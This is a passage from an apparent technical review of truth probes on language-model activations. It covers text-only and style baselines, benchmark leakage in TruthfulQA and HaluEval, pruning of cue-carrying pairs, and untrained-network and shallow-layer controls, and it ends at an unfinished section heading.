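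The result for the 13B model is strong evidence that the probe does not read truth. A probe that had learned something irrelevant to the new statements would score about 0.50. This probe scores 0.07, so it separates the two classes very well but reverses them, as a detector for "the first number is larger" would.

Marks and Tegmark found a matching pattern when they plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variance. In the 7B model, statements from the two datasets cluster by surface features, such as whether they contain the token "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separate, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". In the 70B model, they separate along a common direction.

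Their explanation is that the activations contain one feature that goes with truth in both datasets and another that goes with truth in one and against it in the other. Which pattern appears depends on which feature is stronger. A simple model makes this precise. Let $t$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $m$ be +1 if the first number is larger and −1 if it isn't. Suppose the activations are

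$$h = \bar h + t\,\tau + m\,\gamma + \text{other variation}$$

where $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are the vectors for the two features. In *larger_than*, $t$ and $m$ are always equal, so the difference between the mean true and false activations is $2(\tau+\gamma)$. In *smaller_than*, they are always opposite, and the difference is $2(\tau-\gamma)$. The inner product of the two differences is

$$4\left(\lVert\tau\rVert^2 - \lVert\gamma\rVert^2\right)$$

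If the comparison feature $\gamma$ is stronger, the product is negative and the probe transfers with its answers reversed, as in the 13B model. If truth is stronger, the probe transfers correctly. If they are about equally strong, the probe scores near chance.

By this reasoning, the 70B model's 0.55 suggests that the two features nearly cancel, even though its plot shows a common direction. Both can be true because the plot shows only two directions, while the probe uses the whole difference between the means. The probe might instead rank the statements well but have its cut-off in the wrong place, though centring the activations should largely prevent that. An AUROC would distinguish between these explanations because it does not depend on the cut-off.

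In an interactive chart of *larger_than* for an earlier 13B LLaMA model, the second axis of variation appears to be the absolute difference between the numbers. Marks and Tegmark were surprised that the classes are separated no less clearly for close comparisons than for easy ones. If the separating direction encoded x minus y, as the text classifier's score does, close comparisons would sit near the boundary. The direction seems more likely to encode a yes-or-no answer, but the question could be whether the statement is true or whether the first number is larger.

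### Training on both relations

Pooling the two datasets breaks the link between number size and truth. Take the four statements that two numbers can form, and suppose a classifier's score adds up separate contributions from the first number, the second number and the comparing word:

$$s(x, r, y) = f(x) + g(y) + k(r)$$

Then, whatever the contributions are,

$$s(74,\text{larger},61) + s(61,\text{smaller},74) = s(61,\text{larger},74) + s(74,\text{smaller},61)$$

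The true statements are on the left and the false ones on the right. As with the cities and countries, equal totals mean that no cut-off can separate the true statements from the false ones, so the classifier gets at most three of the four right. The 3,960 pooled statements form 990 such groups, which limits its accuracy to 75%. It can reach that limit by judging the "larger" statements correctly and calling every "smaller" statement true.

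The proof also works if we replace $f(x) + g(y)$ with any other quantity that depends only on the two numbers and their order, such as whether the first number is larger. To score well above 75% on the pooled statements, a linear probe would therefore need a feature in which the model has already combined the numbers with the comparing word. That could be a truth feature or a narrower one, such as whether the numbers' order matches the comparing word.

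Garg doesn't report a floor for the pooled statements, but a linear classifier on single words and word pairs should get no more than about 75%, because no pair contains both a number and "larger" or "smaller". Four-word sequences would allow higher accuracy, since "sixty one is larger" and "larger than seventy four" each contain a number and the comparing word. Decision trees could also exceed 75% by combining features. A text classifier for the pooled data should use at least one of these methods, or the floor will be too low.

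For the mass-mean probe, pooling the two datasets removes the comparison feature from the probe's direction, which becomes the average of $2(\tau+\gamma)$ and $2(\tau-\gamma)$, or $2\tau$. The remaining vector contains whatever correlates with truth in both datasets, and we can't tell from the algebra whether that is truth itself.

### Transfer to Spanish translations

Marks and Tegmark tested probes trained on both relations on *sp_en_trans*, whose statements have no numbers and no comparisons. Mass-mean probes scored 0.97 in both the 13B and the 70B model, or about 343 of 354 statements. Logistic regression and CCS also scored above 95%. Garg's text classifier, trained on the same number statements, scored 0.49, with an interval of 0.44 to 0.55. The share of headroom is therefore

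$$U = \frac{0.97 - 0.49}{1 - 0.49} = 0.94$$

Moving the floor to either end of its interval changes this only to 0.93 or 0.95.

The floor could hardly have been much higher, because the number statements share almost no words with the translations. It still rules out an accidental cue in spelling or sentence length. The probes' success must therefore come from something that the language model's representations of "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four" and a correct translation of a Spanish word have in common. That common feature can't be number size, which has no counterpart in the translations and cancels out in the pooled training data anyway.

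True comparisons and true translations could still share features other than truth. True translations are much more probable as text than false ones, and the same may hold for comparisons. More people also believe the true statements of both kinds than the false ones. A model might represent whether the last item in a sentence fits what came before, as "seventy-four" does after "sixty-one is smaller than" and the right English word does after a Spanish one. A probe that transfers from number comparisons to Spanish translations could be reading any of these features instead of truth.

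Steering gives a less tidy result. Marks and Tegmark used the probes' directions to push the model's verdicts on Spanish statements both ways. For mass-mean probes, the average effects, where 1 again means a complete change of verdict, were:

| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *larger_than* | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
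| Both relations | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

If $\gamma$ were only about numbers, removing it from the direction shouldn't change verdicts on Spanish words, and in the 70B model it doesn't. In the 13B model, removing it sharply reduces the effect, although the pooled direction classifies the Spanish statements more accurately than the one from *larger_than* alone. Perhaps the part that cancels between the two relations isn't purely about numbers in that model. Or removing it may leave a shorter vector, and the model's verdict may depend on the vector's length as well as its direction. A steering control with random vectors of the same length would help separate these explanations. Marks and Tegmark describe the result as surprising and leave it unexplained.

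### Evidence from newer models

The reversal scores come from LLaMA-2, a 2023 model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reused both number datasets on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, comparing the base models with versions trained further to follow instructions. It repeated Marks and Tegmark's experiment of copying activations from a true statement into a false one, and mapped where this pushed the model's output towards "TRUE".

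For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps for the base and instruction-tuned versions correlate at 0.997 on *larger_than* and 0.981 on *smaller_than*, the lowest of the seven datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest difference at the subject and object positions was 0.1 for "larger" and 0.5 for "smaller". Du and colleagues also found that the truth direction stays very similar after the additional training. A probe with the reversal problem in a base model may therefore keep it in the tuned one. However, the maps show only where the numbers influence the verdict, not whether one direction works for both relations.

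Negation is a similar case, because adding "not" also flips the label while the other words stay the same. Bao and colleagues tested on six topics whether probes trained on plain statements carry over to negated ones. The probes carried over on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in both Llama-2-13B and the newer Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. If comparisons follow the same pattern, a small model from 2024 or later could do better than the older 13B model's 0.07, though its size alone wouldn't guarantee it.

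The layer may matter as much as the model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, however, they ranked negated statements in almost exactly the wrong order, with an AUROC near 0. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A reversal score for "larger" and "smaller" taken at a single layer could therefore reflect the choice of layer. Running the test at every layer would show whether a shared feature replaces the comparison feature in deeper layers.

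### Comparisons without number words

The comparisons could use things that have a size, such as rivers, instead of numbers, because the letters in "Danube" don't reveal its length. But if the dataset again contains every ordered pair, the test statements would have to be about rivers that are absent from training. Otherwise, a text classifier would see each river in dozens of labelled comparisons and could learn a weight for its name that reflects its rank. Number words are harder to hold out, because "seventy-four" shares its parts with "seventy-one" and "fifty-four".

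Comparisons between real things also introduce new shortcuts. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as which of two rivers is longer, covering ten attributes from atomic number to stadium capacity. It asked each question in both orders, used templates for both the higher and the lower value, and asked for the values separately. The models often chose the wrong item even when their own figures would have given the right answer.

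Three cues influenced these choices: which item came first, which was more popular, and which had a name more closely associated with words like "longest". Order had the largest effect. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it chose more often. Popularity had a smaller effect, roughly 10 to 25%, but it appeared across model sizes.

To separate the cues, Lehmann and colleagues built a subset in which each cue points to the right answer half the time and all combinations of cues are equally common. A fourth factor, whether the model's own figures give the right order, brings the number of combinations to 16. This balancing protects only against cues that someone has thought to measure. They studied the models' answers and trained no truth probes, but the same design would suit a probe dataset. If the test set included both relations, both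 orders and unfamiliar items, neither "the first item is larger" nor "the famous item is larger" would predict the truth label.

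## Answer style in question-answering benchmarks

Researchers also train and test truth probes on question-answering benchmarks, whose answers are natural text rather than filled-in templates. The true answers may still differ from the false ones in style, for example by being shorter or denying something more often. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) measured how well style alone predicts whether an answer is labeled true.

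### Six features of an answer

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds. Its two-choice version has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. The classifier that Namjoo and colleagues built never sees the question. It receives only six numbers calculated from the answer:

| Feature | Change in AUROC without it |
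|---|---|
| Number of negation words, such as "no", "not" and "nothing" | −0.074 |
| Average word length | −0.025 |
| Share of hedging words, such as "probably" and "often" | −0.007 |
| Number of words | −0.005 |
| Whether the answer opens with a negation | −0.001 |
| Number of different words divided by total words | +0.003 |

A logistic regression on these features labelled 68.9% of the 1,580 answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. The split between training and test data kept both answers to each question together. Randomly swapping the labels within pairs gave an average AUROC of 0.497.

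Most of the signal comes from negation. About 25% of true answers open with a negation, against 6% of false answers, so labeling an answer true only if it opens with one would be right about 59.5% of the time. The opening-negation feature looks useless in the table because the negation count largely duplicates it. Removing both features lowers the AUROC to 0.592. The word "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones.

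The correct answer to a question about a misconception is naturally often a denial, such as "no" or "nothing happens". A probe could therefore learn to favour denials without distinguishing true claims from false ones.

### Leakage in other benchmarks

Namjoo and colleagues ran the same audit on 13 other benchmarks. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | What the label says | AUROC from six features |
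|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Whether an answer is accurate or hallucinated | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | The same, for medical research questions | 0.821 |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.641 |
| FEVER | Whether evidence supports a claim | 0.578 |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-no question | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Which of two practical solutions works | 0.509 |

A hallucination is model output that is false or that its source doesn't support. In HaluEval QA, hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3. The six features distinguish the two with an AUROC of 0.973, which falls to 0.544 without the features for answer length, word length and word variety. Benchmarks that reuse the data have the same problem. HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, and the six features reach an AUROC of 0.971 on those examples.

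MedHallu pairs the conclusion of a medical study with a hallucinated answer written by a language model. Word count alone distinguishes the two with an AUROC of 0.710, so length is only part of the surface cue.

These figures are lower estimates of leakage, because six features can't capture every difference in style or any cue that depends on the question. For instance, "no" might be the true answer more often for questions that start with "Can" than for those that start with "Who".

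Namjoo and colleagues cite a higher figure, 83%, from Chandak and colleagues, who fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-4B to choose among TruthfulQA answers without the question. However, a pretrained model can use facts it has learned as well as the style of the answers.

### Pruning the pairs that carry the cue

Namjoo and colleagues also propose an algorithm, Audit-Prune, that removes question pairs until the six features barely predict the label. For each pair $i$ and feature $f$, let $\Delta_{i,f}$ be the true answer's value minus the false answer's, in standard deviations. Let $\bar\Delta_f$ be the average of these differences over all remaining pairs, and $\beta_f$ the classifier's weight for the feature. The pair's score is

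$$b_i = \sum_f |\beta_f|\,|\Delta_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta_{i,f}\,\bar\Delta_f > 0\}$$

The last factor is 1 if the pair's difference points the same way as the average, and 0 otherwise. A pair whose true answer contains an extra "no" therefore gets a high score, while an extra "no" in the false answer adds nothing. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Fit the classifier to the current pairs and measure its cross-validated AUROC.
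2. If the AUROC is above a chosen threshold, remove the pair with the highest score and return to step 1.
3. Once the AUROC reaches the threshold, go through the removed pairs and restore any whose return keeps it at or below the threshold.
4. Repeat step 3 until no more pairs can return.

With a threshold of 0.53, the algorithm removed 403 of the original 790 pairs and restored 89, leaving 476. The audit's AUROC fell to 0.528 and its accuracy to 52.2%. A simpler version that scored the pairs once and removed them in that order, instead of refitting after every removal, never got the AUROC below 0.583, probably because the classifier can use other cues as the most obvious ones disappear.

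The search doesn't always find the largest possible set. It kept 536 pairs at a threshold of 0.56 but only 497 at the looser threshold of 0.57, which the set of 536 would also have met.

The final AUROC is also an optimistic estimate, because the algorithm chose the pairs to make that score low. The remaining answers still contain negations, but these now point to the true answer in some pairs and the false answer in others. The cue therefore roughly cancels out for this classifier, though perhaps not for a more flexible one.

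Pruning also changes the mix of topics. All 37 categories keep at least one pair, but only 1 of 10 questions about politics and 6 of 22 about superstitions remain, compared with 78 of 100 in the general "Misconceptions" category. A probe's score could therefore change after pruning because the questions left are easier or harder, even if the probe never used style.

An older method, AFLite, removes the examples that are easiest to classify from neural text embeddings. When Namjoo and colleagues used it to select 476 pairs, the six features still reached an AUROC of 0.603. AFLite may remove some examples because of factual information in the embeddings rather than style.

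### Reversing the cues in the test answers

To see whether other classifiers learn the style cue, Namjoo and colleagues built a test set of 131 new questions in which the cue favors the wrong answer. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote true answers of 7 to 10 words with no negation or hedging, and false answers of 13 to 18 words that opened with a negation and included a hedge. For example, the true answer about juice cleanses is "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously without special diets", and the false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". A second language model checked the truth labels, and the researchers then checked every pair against sources.

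The nine classifiers are logistic regressions trained on TruthfulQA answers, each using vectors from a frozen model. Six are linear probes on the final-layer activations of ordinary language models, averaged over all tokens. The other three use models designed to encode text. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each classifier picked the true answer, after training on all 790 pairs or on the pruned 476. The "natural" test set has 131 factual questions whose answers Claude wrote with no instructions to add or avoid style cues.

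| Source of the vectors | Type of classifier | Reversed cues: all → pruned | Natural: all → pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Probe on activations | 26.7 → 45.0 | 63.4 → 61.1 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Probe on activations | 42.7 → 63.4 | 64.1 → 61.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Probe on activations | 43.5 → 58.0 | 61.1 → 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Probe on activations | 47.3 → 51.9 | 67.9 → 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Probe on activations | 58.8 → 57.3 | 61.1 → 58.8 |
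| Qwen2.5-3B | Probe on activations | 58.8 → 63.4 | 66.4 → 63.4 |
| ModernBERT-base | Classifier on an encoder's summary token | 61.8 → 73.3 | 53.4 → 48.1 |
| BGE-large | Classifier on sentence embeddings | 34.4 → 45.8 | 64.9 → 60.3 |
| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | Classifier on sentence embeddings | 63.4 → 68.7 | 64.1 → 64.1 |
| Six style features | Classifier with no neural network | 0.0 → 0.0 | 59.5 → 67.9 |

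The Llama probe trained on all the pairs does much worse than guessing when the cues are reversed, so it must rely on something that points to the wrong answer. Pruning the training data raised accuracy significantly for five of the nine classifiers: Llama, SmolLM2, Phi, ModernBERT and BGE-large. The first three results would remain significant after correcting for nine tests. The Llama probe averaged only 24.2% accuracy when trained on random sets of 476 pairs, so the smaller training set doesn't explain its improvement after pruning.

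The false answers are often awkwardly written, which may make this test hard for reasons other than style. But the test answers were the same before and after pruning, so awkwardness alone can't explain why accuracy rose. The change in topics might explain part of the increase, and random subsets don't control for that change.

Pruning didn't significantly change any of the nine classifiers' scores on the natural test set. But that set contains style cues. The six-feature classifier, trained on the pruned pairs, scored 67.9% on it, higher than any of the nine. Accuracy between 60% and 70% on this set is therefore weak evidence that a probe reads truth.

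### What the audit implies for truth probes

Like any text-only baseline, the audit can't show that a given probe relies on the cue. The reversed test provides more direct evidence, but only for probes on averaged final-layer activations. Most truth probes use the activations of a single token at a middle layer and might respond differently.

A probe trained and tested on the two-choice TruthfulQA should beat the six-feature classifier's AUROC of 0.715 rather than 0.5. A probe that scores 0.80 closes only 30% of the gap between that classifier and a perfect score. A high TruthfulQA score would be better evidence that a probe reads truth if the probe was trained on *cities* and *neg_cities*. Those datasets contain "not" equally often in true and false statements, so a probe can't learn from them that denials tend to be true.

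*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.998 for a linear probe on HaluEval with a Llama model. This is 0.498 above chance, but only 0.025 above what the six style features achieve on HaluEval's question-answering data.

### Activation-based detectors against length and style

Several studies have compared activation-based hallucination detectors with baselines that use only answer length. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports length-only AUROCs of 0.546 on TruthfulQA and, for dialogue, 0.610 on HaluEval's dialogue data and 0.511 on FaithDial. Its probes beat these baselines by more than 0.34, which is strong evidence that they don't depend on length alone. On TruthfulQA, however, the audit found that length matters little and negation matters most, so a length baseline doesn't control for the main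 style cue.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, controlled for length more closely. Their probe reads the activations of a separate language model as that model processes a source text, a question and a finished response, and predicts whether the response contains anything the source doesn't support. On the RAGTruth benchmark, length alone reached an AUROC of 0.664 and their best probe 0.894. When they compared only responses in the same tenth of the length range, the probe still reached 0.881.

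A probe could also use writing style as a shortcut in RAGTruth. The benchmark pools responses from six language models, and the share with unsupported content ranges from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B, so a probe that only detected which model wrote a response could do better than chance. Scoring each model's responses separately removes this advantage, and the probe's average AUROC is then 0.857.

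Rathmayr and colleagues also tested their probes on HaluEval without retraining. The probes' AUROCs were 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summarisation. The paper reports no length baseline for this test. Hallucinated answers in HaluEval QA are almost five times as long as accurate ones, so even a weak tendency to rate long answers as hallucinated would raise the AUROC. The high question-answering scores are therefore less convincing than the length-controlled result on RAGTruth.

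Some detectors that use activations without training on labels do no better than answer length. One of them, EigenScore, samples several answers to a question and measures how much their activations vary. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested it on three question-answering datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B, EigenScore averaged an AUROC of 0.747, while the spread of the sampled answers' lengths averaged 0.751. With Mistral-7B, EigenScore averaged 0.694, while the sampled answers' mean length averaged 0.713. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

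Li, Ma and Wang (2026) used the broadest baseline in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. It combines the prompt, the answer's text and format, the model's token probabilities and its consistency across repeated answers. They then added activations and measured the gain, as in conditional probing. They used two cybersecurity tasks: recalling identifiers from two catalogues, where an error meant producing an identifier that doesn't exist, and answering multiple-choice questions. The share of headroom is calculated assuming a maximum score of 1.

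| Task | Model | Baseline AUROC | With activations | Gain | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Recall | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 14% |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.849 | 0.029 | 16% |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.060 | 24% |

The gains on multiple-choice questions are at least 15 times as large as those on recall, but they are much closer when measured as shares of the headroom above the baseline. The recall baseline is high partly because the same identifiers can appear in both training and test data. A classifier that saw only the identifiers in Qwen's answers reached 0.983, and it could have done so by memorising which ones exist.

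Llama's gain on multiple choice was larger partly because the baseline included only the text of the selected option, while Llama's responses often also included an explanation. Adding the full response to the baseline cut the gain from 0.060 to 0.039, or about 17% of the remaining headroom.

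## Shallow layers and untrained networks

Unlike text-only classifiers, two controls use the language model's own architecture but leave out most of what the model learned to compute. A shallow-layer control trains the same probe on the word embeddings or the activations of the first few layers. An untrained-network control trains it on the activations of a network with the same architecture but random weights.

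Suppose one probe scores 94% on the embeddings and another scores 95% at layer 15. The deeper probe might still depend on something the model computed in between, but its accuracy is no evidence of that, because a probe can do almost as well without the computation. A large gap between the two scores would be evidence that the computation matters, provided the shallow probe had access to the words.

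### Why the full stop scores 50% at layer 0

Truth probes are usually applied at the full stop that ends a statement. At layer 0, the full stop has the same embedding in every statement, so the probe gives every statement the same output. If half the statements are true, its accuracy is exactly 50% and its AUROC is 0.5, however strong the cues in the wording are. This holds even for *larger_than*, which Garg's text-only classifier labels almost perfectly. If accuracy on *larger_than* then climbs to 99%, the first layers may only have copied information about the number words to the full stop, so the climb alone does not show deep processing.

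In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) probed video-language models for whether the footage so far contains the evidence needed to answer a question. Layer 0 is at chance by construction at the prompt's last token, so they used the raw image embeddings as their baseline. On one set of short clips, the image embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.654 and the main probe reached 0.874, a gain of 0.220. A comparison with chance would have overstated the gain as 0.374.

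The equivalent for text is to average the embeddings of all the tokens in the statement. These are the best scores that a linear probe could get from three possible inputs at layer 0:

| Input | *larger_than* | *cities* |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the full stop | 50% | 50% |
| Embedding of the last word | 55% | about 50% |
| Average embedding of all tokens | 91% | about 50% |

The figures for *larger_than* assume that the tokenizer separates "seventy" from "four" and treats "Sixty" and "sixty" as different tokens. The last word is then only the units word of the second number, which is a weak cue. The average includes every word but not their order, though the capital letter still shows which tens word came first. A probe on the average can therefore do as well as a classifier that sees both tens words in order.

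On *cities*, the probe's score is the sum of one contribution from the city and one from the country, so the argument about equal totals applies again. It applies even if the embedding of "Baghdad" encodes that the city is in Iraq, because a linear probe on the average embedding cannot detect whether the city and country match. Accuracy near 50% therefore doesn't show that the embeddings lack geographical facts. A better test would give the city and country embeddings separately to a probe with a hidden layer.

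The probe should also use the average over tokens at every other layer. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy could come from the change of input. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026), a study of emotions, averages over the tokens at the embedding layer and at all 28 layers above it.

### Position embeddings and sentence length

The full stop isn't always uninformative at layer 0. GPT-2 and some other older models have a learned vector for each position in the text and add it to the word's embedding. If the full stop is the $n$-th token, its layer-0 vector is

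$$h_0 = e_{\text{full stop}} + p_n$$

where $e$ is the word embedding and $p_n$ is the vector for position $n$. The position of the last token is the length of the text, so a probe can learn to read length from it. On data such as HaluEval QA, where hallucinated answers are much longer than accurate ones, this probe could score far above chance before the model has processed a single word.

LLaMA models encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention component, so their layer-0 vectors don't contain it. From the first layer onwards, the vector at the full stop can still contain information about the text's length. For example, if attention spreads evenly over $n$ tokens, the marker at the start of the text contributes a share of $1/n$, which shrinks as the text gets longer. This can also happen in an untrained network. Comparing only statements with the same number of tokens removes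 this cue.

### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights still moves information between tokens and transforms it, but it has learned no facts or grammar. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, showed how well a probe can do on such a network. They used LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word, and probes with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging and supertagging, which uses 1,327 finer tags that describe how each word combines with its neighbours.

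The table compares the first layers of an untrained LSTM and a language model trained on 63 million sentences. The simple baseline gives each word its most common tag in the training data.

| Task | Labelled data used | Simple baseline | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | All | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
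| Supertags | All | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When probes are trained on all the labels, the untrained network is only 3 points behind the trained one on parts of speech and less than 8 behind on supertags. With 1% of the labels, it falls below the simple baseline on both tasks, while the trained network's score drops much less. Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes with plenty of labels memorise combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a single activation, and the untrained networks beat all the trained ones. A random network preserves the words well, and a probe with enough labels can learn the tags from them.

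The *larger_than* dataset is closer to the case with plenty of labels, because its number words recur so often. A truth probe on an untrained network would probably score well above chance on it. Repeating the comparison between trained and untrained networks with fewer labels would show whether the trained model's activations make the task easier to learn.

Probes also predicted parts of speech more accurately from the untrained LSTM's first layer than from its second (93.7% against 90.5%), as they did for most of the trained networks. Upper layers held relatively more information about distant words, with or without training. Differences between layers can therefore come from the architecture alone, so a truth probe's accuracy at each layer should be compared with that of a probe on the same layer of the untrained network.

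In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) kept trained word embeddings but combined them into sentence vectors using random projections or random recurrent networks. Most of the useful information was already in the word embeddings. On ten tasks, including sentiment and entailment, the best random method averaged only 1.7 points below InferSent, a sentence encoder trained on labelled data. It averaged 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train, although SkipThought used older word embeddings.

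Researchers could run either version on a truth dataset. Randomising the whole network, including the embeddings, tests whether a probe can learn the labels from randomly encoded words. Randomising only the layers above the trained embeddings tests whether a probe can learn the labels from facts stored with individual words, plus some arbitrary mixing. A high score on the second test would be stronger evidence that the probe doesn't need what the later layers learned to compute, because that network has the same embeddings as the full model.

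Bao and colleagues ran the first version, one of the few such tests on truth data. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, took activations at layer 12 for statements about which class an animal belongs to, and trained four kinds of probe on 70% of them. On the remaining 30%, the AUROCs were 0.50 for logistic regression, 0.50 for a support vector machine (another linear classifier), 0.52 for a multilayer perceptron and 0.58 for the mass-mean probe. With the trained weights, all four scored 1.0.

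They conclude that the truth direction is a product of pretraining. The result makes it very unlikely that the probes learned the labels by themselves. But pretraining also teaches a model which words go together, so the same gap would appear if the probes detected that an animal and its class are closely associated. The test also covers only one layer and one topic. The gap could be smaller on *larger_than*, where the wording is a much stronger cue.

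A low score on a random network can also mean that the probe failed to extract information that was there. When Li and colleagues reset GPT-2's weights, logistic regression tagged parts of speech with only 38.8% accuracy, down from 89.6%, and a multilayer perceptron reached 47.9%. Zhang and Bowman's simple baseline, which uses only the word's identity, got about 90% on a similar tag set. The probes on the random GPT-2 evidently couldn't identify most words, perhaps because they trained for only one pass through the data. Researchers using truth datasets could check for this problem by training the same probe on the same random network to detect whether a given word is present. If the probe fails at that too, its low score on truth is weak evidence that the network lacks the relevant information.

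### Reading accuracy curves

*DePass* (2025) trained a logistic regression at each layer of several Llama and Qwen models, using the last token of prompts from CounterFact and TruthfulQA. Accuracy rose with depth and often passed 90% in the middle to late layers. The rise could reflect the model computing whether the text is true, but a probe that relied on style could also produce a rising curve, because information about a cue such as the word "nothing" in a TruthfulQA answer has to reach the last token before a probe can detect it there.

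Low accuracy at one position may also mean that the information is at another. Marks and Tegmark's experiments with copied activations showed that the two smaller LLaMA-2 models gather information about a statement at its final punctuation. The 70B model did this for *cities* but not for the Spanish translations. A probe on the final punctuation could therefore give a misleading accuracy curve for some datasets.

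Marks and Tegmark also tracked the directions that separate true from false statements across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the directions for *cities* and *neg_cities* are opposite. They are at right angles around layer 12 and line up in later layers.

The simple model for "larger" and "smaller" describes this rotation if $\gamma$ now stands for the close association between a city and its country. If the truth vector $\tau$ and the association vector $\gamma$ are themselves at right angles, the cosine of the angle between the two separating directions is

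$$\cos\phi = \frac{\lVert\tau\rVert^2 - \lVert\gamma\rVert^2}{\lVert\tau\rVert^2 + \lVert\gamma\rVert^2}$$

The value is −1 when the activations contain only association, 0 when the two features are equally strong, and +1 when the activations contain only truth. Marks and Tegmark similarly suggest that the model first computes something like association and later gives more weight to a more abstract feature. A probe's accuracy on *cities* alone would not show this change, because both features predict those labels perfectly.

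### Facts, counting and arithmetic

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured this change at every layer and compared facts with calculations. *Testing the Limits* used instruction-tuned models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from Gemma. Each of its nine tasks has 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true. The probes were logistic regressions on the final full stop, and these are the main results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers:

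| Statement to check | Example | When a probe can read the label |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Almost perfectly from layer 4 |
| A negated fact, or two facts joined by "and" | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Almost perfectly in early to middle layers |
| A count of two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Almost perfectly in early to middle layers |
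| A count of five or six cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Late, with an AUROC of about 0.8 for five cities |
| One calculation | 37 + 15 = 52. | Late: about 0.65 at layer 12, clear separation by layer 25 |
| Two or three calculations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. | Late, with heavy overlap even at layer 25 |

The model can check a claim about two cities by looking up two facts, without counting. Accuracy dropped when the list reached three cities, and adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference. This suggests the difficulty comes from counting, not from the length of the list. However, statement length grows with difficulty across the tasks, and the paper acknowledges that it can't rule out an effect of such surface features.

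The results for single facts show why accuracy in early layers is hard to interpret. Individual words don't predict the labels in *cities*, so the layer-4 probe can't be relying on them, and the model must already have combined the city with the country. Yet the same kind of probe gets negated statements backwards until the middle layers.

To explain the reversal, the paper compares two directions that Bürger and colleagues identified. The general truth direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". The polarity-dependent direction also separates them, but true and false switch sides when the statements are negated. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounts for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounts for about a third. By layer 16, the general direction accounts for more than the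 polarity-dependent one, whose share is falling.

The polarity-dependent direction that early probes use indicates whether the city and country in a statement belong together. This requires some knowledge of geography, so the early probe isn't using a cue in the wording. It isn't reading truth either, because a negated statement is false when the city and country match. The paper's description of early probes as mainly capturing "sentence polarity" is therefore misleading. A feature that recorded only whether a sentence contains "not" couldn't separate true plain statements from false ones, since none of them contain the word.

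Bürger and colleagues analysed only layer 12, where both directions matter, and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. The results for the other layers suggest that layer 12 is halfway through a transition. Probe directions also change sharply in the middle layers and then become more alike, at least for the simple factual tasks. Researchers who analyse a single layer can therefore mistake an intermediate stage for a general property of the model.

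Probes trained on later layers transfer more widely. A probe trained at layer 25 on single calculations, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest kinds of factual statement. The calculations have nothing to do with cities, so this transfer can't depend on geographical associations or shared vocabulary. The probe did less well on the counting tasks, so the features it found may still be narrower than truth.

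The final token could also matter. The paper compared bare statements with prompts that include a question about whether the statement is correct and end in "Answer:". The two kinds of prompt gave very different probe directions. To test whether the colon caused the difference, the paper replaced it with a full stop, which left the directions almost unchanged in the layers where truth becomes readable.

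### What depth can't show

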